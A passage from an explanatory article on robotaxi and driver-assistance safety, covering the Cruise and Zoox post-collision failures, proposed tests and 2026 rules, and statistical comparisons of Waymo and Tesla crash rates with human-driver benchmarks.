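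Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles, updated the software and tested the change in simulation and with vehicles. The recall covered 270 vehicles, and by 21 May Zoox had installed the update on all those in use on public roads. The report gives no test results or details of how the update works, so outsiders can't tell whether Zoox corrected the detection of people lying in those places or made the vehicle remember anyone who had recently been nearby.

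That difference would matter in other incidents. When no sensor can still register the person, better detection doesn't help, but memory does if the software detected the person beforehand. In both crashes, a person had been close to the car moments earlier, and the software let the car move without determining where that person had gone.

### Signals that change their meaning

Driving software relies on regularities such as "people are upright" and "an object that leaves view has moved away". A collision breaks many of them at once:

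| Signal | Usual meaning | Possible meaning after a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Software loses track of a pedestrian | Pedestrian has walked out of view | Pedestrian is on the ground or under the car |
| Object visible beside the car | Object is beside the car | Part of a person who is mostly in front of it |
| No object detected ahead | Road is clear | Car's own body is blocking the view |
| One wheel turns differently | Slippery road or faulty sensor | Something is trapped against the wheel |

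The wipers in the earlier example also became misleading once they broke, but here several signals fail together for the same reason. If two sensors each miss a person 1% of the time, and their misses are independent, both should miss that person once in 10,000 cases. But if a person under the bumper is out of view of both sensors, both will miss them every time. Estimates based on ordinary driving understate that risk because people are hardly ever under the bumper.

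Exponent found that in the Cruise crash, the pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible in a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. Quinn Emanuel cites interview notes in which a remote operator describes seeing her flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. A human driver would treat a thud, a vanished pedestrian and a wheel that won't turn normally as evidence of the same event, but the public account describes no part of Cruise's software that combined these signs.

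### Confounding or a missing state?

The Cruise car's failure is better described as a missing state than as confounding. The pedestrian's position did influence both the sensor readings and the harm that moving would cause. But the public reports do not indicate that Cruise trained its post-collision response on data, so there may have been no learned association to distort. Engineers wrote a rule that depended on where the person was, and the software supplied the wrong location. It had no state for the possibility that someone was under the car in an unknown position. This is closer to Uber's missing goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk than to the tail light in the drone footage.

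True confounding could appear if a company trained the response on human driving. Suppose drivers have 1,000 side impacts, and in 10 of them somebody ends up under the car. The drivers get out and look. They stay put in those 10 cases and pull over in the other 990, so nobody is dragged. If the recordings leave out what the drivers found under the car, they show

P(dragging | pull over) = 0 / 990 = 0

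P(dragging | do(pull over)) = 10 / 1,000 = 1%

The second figure is what would happen if a car pulled over after every impact. A policy that copied the most common action would do that, and it would look perfectly safe judged by the recordings. If the recordings included what the drivers found when they got out to look, the policy could learn to stay still when someone was under the car. Since the policy can't get out to look, it would then need another way to detect a person under the car on the road.

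The two problems need different fixes. A confounded policy needs better recordings or a different training method. Software with a missing state needs a way to represent uncertainty about people nearby and a rule for acting on it, and more data alone won't provide either.

### When stopping somewhere else is riskier

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that a car should reach after a failure. The name is misleading because, as Koopman points out, the usual industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

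Pulling over after a minor bump is usually sensible, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced its design. The benefit has to outweigh the chance of hurting somebody close to the car, though. Let p be the probability that a person is trapped or lying in the way, H the harm from moving in that case, and C the expected harm from staying put. Moving is better only if

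p × H < C

If H is 1,000 times C (an invented ratio), the car should move only when p is below 0.1%. After an impact with an object that the software treats as a possible person, it would need very good evidence to put p that low, and a position from an intermittent track is not good enough.

Waiting reduces p with little downside. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after it detects a collision, and that it not move at all until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who could be under the car. Remote staff can make mistakes too, as one did with a school bus in Austin, so their approval should add to the car's own checks rather than replace them.

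### What Cruise's recall corrected

The defect had been in Cruise's driverless software since October 2021. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 systems and estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower. By Cruise's own estimate, the crash was not extremely unlikely, and a larger fleet would have made another one likely.

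Cruise updated the collision detection system and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Like Uber's simulation after Tempe, this tests the new software only on the scene its developers knew best. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test fleet, but the company had closed its business by the time NHTSA ended the federal investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025), so there is no public record of how well the update worked in driverless service.

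The recall also did not address the events before the impact. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but closed it with a recall about behaviour after collisions. It noted that the Cruise car had taken avoiding action in each of the five pedestrian collisions it identified. That standard is easy to meet, since braking a quarter of a second before impact presumably counted.

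### Rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules rely more on a company's safety management, its written case that the system is safe, and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports collected with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. How thoroughly a company tests for a person under the car may therefore depend largely on whether the company or the authority reviewing its case thinks of the problem.

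Several supporting documents touch on it:

- GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises draft British guidance from April 2026 on obeying police and other road safety agents. Its examples of instructions include "stop after collision" and "move out of way", which could conflict if somebody is trapped.
- SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, would require a root-cause analysis of any collision during testing before approval. If the system had helped to cause it, the company would have to show what it had corrected.
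- UNECE's *ADS* (2026) proposes replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table of the regulation with wording about a "mitigated risk condition". This is a more accurate name, though changing it does not change how a car behaves.

The regulation takes effect in each participating country that has not objected or opted out (United Nations, 2026). In the United States, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global rules, including how they might relate to future American rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a paper the agency submitted to the UN group in October 2026 lists "Post-Crash Behavior" as a separate topic. Regulators have evidently noticed post-crash behaviour, but none of these documents contains a specific test for it.

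### Testing the seconds after contact

A useful test would start at the first contact, where many simulations end. It would include cases where the car should move as well as cases where it should stay still, so that a car that never moved again would fail.

| Staged situation | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Dummy falls beside, in front of or partly under a stationary car | Stay still |
| Car hits a dummy that is already lying on the road | Stop and stay still |
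| Another vehicle hits a dummy in the next lane | Slow down immediately |
| Car has stopped on a dummy's leg and a remote assistant approves moving | Stay still and ask again |
| Light object hits a car standing on a railway crossing, with nobody nearby | Move off the crossing |

The dummy's position should vary in small steps around the whole car, because both crashes involved places where the software's view was poor. The dummy's posture should also vary, because in San Francisco a single raised leg was enough to make the software get the person's location wrong.

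Testers should also find out whether the software remembers people its sensors can no longer detect. They could run a test twice with a dummy in the same spot, out of range of every sensor. In the first run, the dummy moves there in full view of the car. In the second, it is hidden there from the start. The sensors would register the same scene at the end of both runs, so a car that stays still only in the first is using its memory. If it moves in both, better object recognition alone won't solve the problem.

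Engineers need to test errors in combination, because the dragging required two of them. They can introduce a lost track, a wrong impact location, a mislabelled lane edge, a blocked sensor and a slipping wheel. Each error can be present or absent, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations, and testing each combination with the dummy in 12 positions takes 384 runs. Engineers could simulate most of these runs but would have to check some on a track, because simulated images and tyre forces may be unrealistic when a body is against the car.

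Recordings have to continue until the car's final stop. The first two clips sent by Cruise's car, of 3 and 14 seconds, did not show the dragging. Cruise's staff circulated the longer one as evidence that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's crisis team got its first message about the car moving again at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

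## Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers

The Cruise and Zoox incidents exposed particular faults, but a handful of incidents can't show whether robotaxis are safer than the human drivers they replace. To find out, researchers compare robotaxis' crash rate with a human benchmark, the rate at which people crash. The ideal benchmark would be the rate at which people would have crashed on the same miles the robotaxis drove, but researchers have to estimate it from police records of crashes involving people driving other cars, on other streets and at other hours.

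### An invented example: highways and streets

Suppose people crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles on city streets, and drive 70% of their miles on highways. Their overall rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 crashes per million miles. The table compares them with a robotaxi that drives only on city streets and another system that drives mostly on highways.

| | Highway share of miles | Highway rate | Street rate | Overall rate | Human rate on the same mix of roads |
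|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 70% | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Street robotaxi | 0% | none | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Highway system | 90% | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.53 | 1.3 |

The street robotaxi crashes 25% less often than people do on streets, but its overall crash rate is 58% higher than the human one. The highway system's overall crash rate is 19% lower than the human one, even though it crashes more often than people do on both kinds of road. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

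The last column corrects both mistakes by applying the human rates to each system's own mix of roads:

human benchmark = Σ (human crash rate on road type r) × (share of the system's miles on r)

This is the backdoor adjustment again, weighted by the system's miles because the comparison is about those miles. It works for any confounder if someone has recorded both human mileage and human crashes in each category. Police note the hour and the weather of a crash, but there is seldom a record of how many miles people drove at that hour or in that weather.

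### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo says its crash rates for human drivers start from benchmarks that Scanlon and colleagues published in 2024. They divided the number of crashed vehicles in police records by official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, because most of Waymo's driving has been on other roads.

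A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers, not the number of crashes. In the United States in 2022, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. If the crash figure were used, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look about 70% worse.

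A county average still hides differences between a busy centre and quiet suburbs. Waymo therefore uses a method by Chen and colleagues (2024) that divides the map into small cells and applies the formula above to those cells. If Waymo does 10% of its driving in one cell, the human crash rate there gets 10% of the weight.

| Possible confounder or bias | Waymo's adjustment | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
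| Road type | Leaves out freeways | Differences in speed and layout among other roads |
| City and district | Weights human crash rates by Waymo's miles in each cell | Differences between streets within a cell |
| Time of day | None | Human mileage data are yearly averages |
| Weather | Uses the same counties | Days or hours when one side drives less |
| Vehicle age | None in the main figures | Newer cars have better safety features |
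| Unreported human crashes | Assumes people don't report 32% of injury crashes | Local differences in reporting |
| Definition of a crash | Compares injuries and airbag deployments | Differences in how people judge a minor injury |

NHTSA estimates that police learn of only 68% of injury crashes nationally. Dividing the recorded number by 0.68 to correct for this raises the human benchmark by 47%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries. For crashes with only property damage, its website lists the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The first figure would multiply the human rate by 2.5 and the second by 3.3, which is a good reason to concentrate on more serious crashes.

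### Waymo's results up to June 2026

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main published study in this series. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

Waymo has since applied the same general method to 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are rough estimates, calculated as if the human benchmark were exact.

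| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The first interval is the widest because it is based on only three crashes. An underlying average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes could plausibly have produced that count. The count may also rise, because Waymo classifies these injuries from police reports and sets a case aside as "unknown" until it obtains the report. With six more cases, the reduction would be 84%.

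The reductions differ a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against an expected 72. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction in rear-end injury crashes was only 48%, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

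The confidence intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark, which are the bigger concern with this many miles of driving.

### Which crashes count

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

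The IIHS researchers' main difficulty was that self-driving companies and human drivers report different kinds of crashes. A federal order required the companies to report almost any contact, including scrapes that drivers wouldn't normally report to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police (yes, maybe or no), ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Since June 2025 the companies' reporting threshold has been closer to the one for human drivers, so a fall in minor crashes around that date may only reflect the new rule.

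Their answers can be used to calculate Waymo's crash rate under different definitions. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes that count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

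The same driving can look much worse or much better than human driving, depending on how a crash is defined. Teoh and colleagues chose the definition in the middle row, which puts Waymo's crash rate 60% to 75% below that of human drivers (95% interval). Waymo would only have matched human drivers if Teoh and colleagues were wrong about roughly 139 of the 308 crashes they marked "no", which seems unlikely.

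A smaller possible error is that the method undercounts the crashes that reached the police. Across all companies, the federal data include a mention of police involvement for 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 68% of the "yes" ones. Teoh and colleagues infer that their method, if anything, overcounts these crashes, but the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is many crashes. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, more than the 64 in the main result, and the reduction would be 59%. That figure probably understates the reduction, because police may also attend a robotaxi crash that they would ignore between two ordinary cars.

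Early comparisons reported high crash rates because they included minor contacts. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found rates from 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles across human ride-hail drivers, supervised test cars and driverless cars in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues' rate for human drivers in that area, based on police-reported crashes, is 2.4. Comparing the robotaxi rate from one study with the human rate from the other would therefore be meaningless.

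### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, so it has a margin of error running from roughly 4% to 58%. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the difference. Austin had two Waymo crashes, too few to support a conclusion.

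The injury figures support that suggestion. Human drivers in the San Francisco and Phoenix areas had almost the same rate of police-reported injury crashes, 1.27 and 1.33 per million miles. But the rate for all other police-reported crashes was about 1.1 in San Francisco and 3.3 in Phoenix. This is probably because a smaller share of minor crashes around San Francisco are reported to the police, though drivers there may also have fewer of them. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting, $300 compared with $1,000 in California. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than human drivers' rate.

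The choice of area also affects the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, because official mileage is reported by urban area. Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, where traffic is denser. Waymo's own benchmark, which is weighted towards the places where its cars drive, is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, it would be about 4.6, or 3.6 times the IIHS figure. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks agree to within about 2% once that allowance is removed.

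The two studies cover different periods, so the map cells may not account for the whole gap in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth there, because people driving in Oakland's suburbs face different risks. But a lot depends on it, since San Francisco contributes 553 of the 1,024 injury crashes that human drivers would have had. It is worth checking what happens to the overall result with a less favourable benchmark:

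| Human benchmark | Expected injury crashes | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 1,024 | 82% |
| No allowance for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
| IIHS rate for the San Francisco area, with the allowance | 625 | 71% |
| IIHS rate for the San Francisco area, no allowance | 425 | 57% |

The last row is deliberately unfavourable to Waymo because it includes minor injuries that Waymo had to report but excludes all those that human drivers didn't report. Even so, Waymo has fewer than half the expected injury crashes.

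Differences between cities matter much less. In the IIHS comparison, Phoenix accounted for 43% of the human driving and 56% of Waymo's. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mix of cities changes the overall reduction from 68% to 67%.

The mileage in the denominator can also be wrong. Between 2023 and 2024, the official estimate of miles driven by humans in Phoenix fell by 18% while the number of crashes hardly changed, which raised the human crash rate from 4.56 to 5.55. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, but found that the drop made little difference to their conclusions.

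### Hours, weather, newer cars and empty seats

Nobody has fully adjusted these figures for time of day. According to Waymo, human crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo does more of its driving at night, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks. But Waymo's cars could instead be relatively worse in the dark, and the share of crashes alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

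Weather is probably a minor factor so far. 3% of Waymo's crashes and 5% of human ones happened on wet roads, and none of Waymo's five cities gets much snow. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about driving in snow.

Road speed could matter more. Roads with limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes but only 8% of human crashes in the IIHS study. Slow city streets may have more crashes per mile than wide suburban roads, but the crashes are usually less severe. Waymo's map cells correct for part of this, because fast and slow roads are often in different places, but a cell can contain both.

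Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. In a study of about 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. For property damage, the figures were 88% and 86%. Newer human-driven cars therefore have fewer claims than average, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

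Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang (2026) tried to measure this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using federal data on several companies. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving any driverless car, 44% of those involving an occupied driverless car, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates, although empty and occupied trips may also differ in route and time of day.

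Teoh and colleagues found an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers. If every Waymo had been carrying passengers, and Jang's ratio between occupied and all cars applied, the reduction would have been roughly 70%. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not someone is in the car. The airbag figure is the best answer to the objection that empty cars have no passengers to injure, since it shows a similar reduction of 82% and doesn't need to be adjusted for unreported injuries.

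Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the purpose of the comparison. A city that wants fewer injuries per mile of traffic can count empty seats as a benefit, but empty seats on other trips don't make a robotaxi any safer for a passenger choosing between it and a taxi.

### Comparisons that need no mileage

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for this kind of study. To include the other companies, researchers have compared the types of crashes instead of crash rates.

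In a matched case-control study summarised by Jang, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles, taken from California and federal reports, with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions, taken from California's police database. Automated vehicles did better in most situations. But their odds of crashing were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as high when turning.

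These figures are easy to misread as crash rates. In this invented example, robotaxis and human drivers each cover the same number of miles:

| | Crashes at dawn or dusk | Other crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 210 |
| Robotaxis | 5 | 20 |

The odds ratio is (5 / 20) / (10 / 210) = 5.25, even though the robotaxis have half as many crashes at dawn or dusk as the human drivers. The ratio is high because the robotaxis' advantage is even greater at other times. It could also be high if robotaxis drove more at dawn or dusk. Matching crashes on the conditions in which they happened doesn't solve this, because the number of miles driven without a crash is still unknown.

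The study has two further weaknesses. It combined automated driving systems with driver assistance, in which a human supervises the car, and the company reports included contacts too minor for the police database. If cars often scrape something while turning at low speed, the difference in reporting alone could make turning look dangerous for automated cars. The finding on dawn and dusk is still worth checking against the miles driven at those hours, since low sun and changing light could affect cameras.

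Jang's own study separated the two kinds of system and used national police data for comparison. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into standard types. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This appears to contradict the turning result, but Jang considers the two studies too different to compare directly. The finding is also uncertain, because when Jang set an upper limit on the driverless share using recorded vehicle movements instead of the model's labels, the two shares could have been equal under one way of weighting the human data.

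Rear-end collisions provide a better check on confounding. Each two-car collision has one striking car and one struck car, so the two roles are equally common among human drivers. Heavier or lighter traffic should change both rates by about the same factor. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars struck another car from behind twice and were struck from behind 13 times. Their rate of striking was 91% lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of being struck was 40% lower, though the second difference could be due to chance.

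Easier roads or missing reports might explain a 40% fall in the rates of both striking and being struck, but they can't easily explain why striking fell so much further. The robotaxi's rate of being struck is no higher than the human rate, as it should be if the imbalance came from abrupt braking that caused others to hit it. Jang found nearly the same imbalance in more serious crashes across companies, with about 12 driverless cars striking for every 100 struck.

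### Other objections and Waymo's replies

Waymo's employees wrote or helped write most of these studies, and chose the outcomes and adjustments. Waymo points out that it publishes the case numbers and the miles for each map cell, so others can repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is a real check because its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count and used a different benchmark. It still depends on Waymo for the mileage, which no federal rule requires companies to report. Waymo's reported mileage would have to be about three times the true figure for its crash rate in that study to equal the human rate.

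The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model identified only 7 of them from the companies' descriptions. Human readers may do better, but they also rely on the companies' accounts. Counts of injuries and airbag deployments depend less on how those accounts are worded.

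Changes in the software are harder to account for. Waymo's total combines miles driven by every version since its driverless service began, and the fleet is growing quickly. Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million miles in March 2026, so about 50 million miles, almost a fifth of the June total, were driven in the next three months. If a bad update had doubled the rate of injury crashes throughout those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%, and few people would have noticed.

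Waymo replies that splitting the data by version leaves too few crashes for firm conclusions, and that it tests each release separately before using it. The argument about too few crashes was stronger when the fleet was small. At the current injury rate, 50 million miles produce about 34 injury crashes, enough to detect a doubling of that rate. Quarterly results, adjusted for where the cars drove, would be more useful than one growing total.

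Quartz also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. Reweighting the human crashes accounts for which districts Waymo serves, but not for which streets its cars use within them. If a robotaxi takes a detour to avoid a dangerous junction, part of its lower crash rate comes from the route. Passengers benefit from that, but a city wouldn't get the same result on every street. The figures don't apply to freeways, new cities or other companies either.

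Another criticism is that the average human driver is too low a standard. Streetsblog made this point about the IIHS study, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating a benchmark that includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. If sober drivers had half the average injury crash rate (an assumed figure), Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 82%.

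Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as Waymo's illegal passes of school buses.

### Injuries and deaths

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver in the same cities. Studies using police records, insurance claims and independently judged crash reports all find a reduction, and it is too large for any one of the known biases to explain. Its exact size is less certain, but a figure between about 60% and 80% seems defensible, depending on the benchmark and the treatment of empty cars.

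Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its fatal crash rate differs from that of human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same risk as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

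At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. One or none would be good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but two could still be luck. However, the human rate includes many faster roads, where crashes are more often deadly. If the human rate on Waymo's streets were half as high, the expected number would be three, and even zero would be borderline evidence of a lower rate. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its figure for serious injuries includes fatal crashes, so the 95% reduction in that figure makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't measure it.

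Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This suggests that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But because human drivers caused the original crashes, the simulations can't include crashes that only a robotaxi would cause, such as one where the car drives off with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

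## Tesla's safety figures and who was driving at impact

Waymo's cars drive themselves for the whole trip, so it is clear which miles and crashes to count. In a Tesla with driver assistance, a person decides when to switch the system on, supervises it and can take over at any moment. Any comparison of driving with and without the system therefore depends on which miles people use it for, and on whether the person or the system counts as the driver when a crash happens.

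### How Tesla counts miles and crashes

Tesla has two such systems. Drivers have used Autopilot mostly on freeways, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, turns and traffic lights. Since 2018 Tesla has published the average distance between crashes. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag.

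Tesla's cars report crashes automatically. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, defines a "major collision" as one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. InsideEVs quotes a similar five-second rule for Autopilot.

Tesla's most prominent claims compare FSD with the average American vehicle. In November 2025 its highway figures were 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 1.5 million for the average vehicle, a ratio of 5.9. But Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that manually driven Teslas with modern safety features covered 5 million miles per major collision, which reduces the ratio to 1.8. The average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks features such as automatic emergency braking,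 so differences between the cars explain much of the larger ratio.

The figure for the average vehicle is also doubtful. Tesla divides all the miles driven in the United States by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Koopman objects that many of those crashes didn't set off an airbag, so Tesla would not count them as major collisions for its own cars.

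Tesla's claims have since grown. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of the company, reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that Tesla now advertises nine times fewer major collisions. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports a higher claim and says that US senators have asked for evidence.

### Goodall's reanalysis of Autopilot

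Comparing Teslas with the system on and off removes most of the difference between cars, but not the difference between roads. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, tried to correct for the difference between roads using Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021. Tesla published crash rates but not the number of crashes or miles, so he had to get the missing information from other sources.

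A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, showed that 93% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways. A separate study of 3,500 American drivers showed that they crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. If that ratio holds for Teslas, each reported rate gives a freeway rate:

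freeway rate = reported rate / (freeway share + 2.01 × other share)

For the first quarter of 2021, in crashes per 100 million miles:

Autopilot: 23.9 / (0.93 + 2.01 × 0.07) = 22.3

Manual: 48.8 / (0.30 + 2.01 × 0.70) = 28.6

That quarter, the crash rate with Autopilot was 51% lower than the rate without it before the adjustment and 22% lower after. Averaged over all eleven quarters, the difference fell from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot.

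Goodall also adjusted the crash rates for age. Tesla owners were mostly middle-aged or older, and few were under 25, the age group that crashes most. Adjusting to match the ages of American drivers in general raised the rates by about 11%. The adjustment matters when comparing Tesla drivers with the average driver, but it has little effect on the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving because it raises both rates.

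He lists five assumptions:

- The ratio of 2.01 applies to Teslas.
- The 28 cars, driven largely around Boston in or before 2018, represent Tesla drivers in general.
- Roads of the same type are equally risky with and without Autopilot.
- Roads with limits of 55 mph or more are freeways.
- The crashes behind the ratio of 2.01 are about as severe as those Tesla counts.

The result depends heavily on the first and last of these. Goodall used crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police, whereas Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint. Putting other ratios into his formula changes the answer:

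| Crash rate off freeways ÷ rate on freeways | Where the ratio comes from | Autopilot compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Airbag crashes in the study of 3,500 drivers | 47% lower |
| 2.0 | Goodall's choice | 10% lower |
| 3.5 | Major collisions in manually driven Teslas, 2025 | 34% higher |

The first ratio comes from only about nine crashes. The last comes from more than 12,000, but Tesla defines a highway differently from Goodall and the figures are several years newer. Goodall's work therefore shows that road type could account for most or all of Autopilot's apparent advantage, but the 10% is not a precise estimate of any advantage that remains after accounting for road type.

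### Tesla's newer figures

*Article 39* contains much better data because Tesla separates collisions and miles by road type. The figures cover North America from January to October 2025. The manual group consists of Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking.

| Type of road | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Major collisions per million miles, manual | With FSD | Reduction |
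|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Arterial (other main roads) | 10% | 11% | 0.46 | 0.14 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 33% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 50% |
| Local access | 11% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 40% |

Across all roads, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. But FSD drove a larger share of its miles on highways, where collisions are rarer. At manual driving's collision rates, FSD's mix of roads would have led to about 752 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer. Adjusting for road type reduces FSD's advantage, whereas it nearly eliminated Autopilot's.

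Tesla acknowledges that these figures are not causal estimates and do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. On its public safety page, however, Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

The missing factors could explain much of the 49% difference if drivers tend to use FSD in easier conditions, but only a strong imbalance would explain all of it. Suppose that crashes are three times as common per mile in difficult conditions, which make up 40% of manual miles but only 10% of FSD miles. FSD's crash rate would then be a third lower even if the system had no effect, because its relative rate would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 for manual driving. With the same shares of miles, difficult conditions would have to be nearly six times as dangerous as easier ones to explain the whole 49%.

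The two groups of cars differ as well. The FSD group includes only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group also includes older ones. Koopman adds that people who pay for FSD may drive differently from other owners, and that some of the worst crashes destroy the equipment that would report them. He concludes that FSD could be safer or more dangerous than manual driving in comparable conditions. He was writing about the November 2025 report. *Article 39* divides roads more finely, but this addresses only some of his objections.

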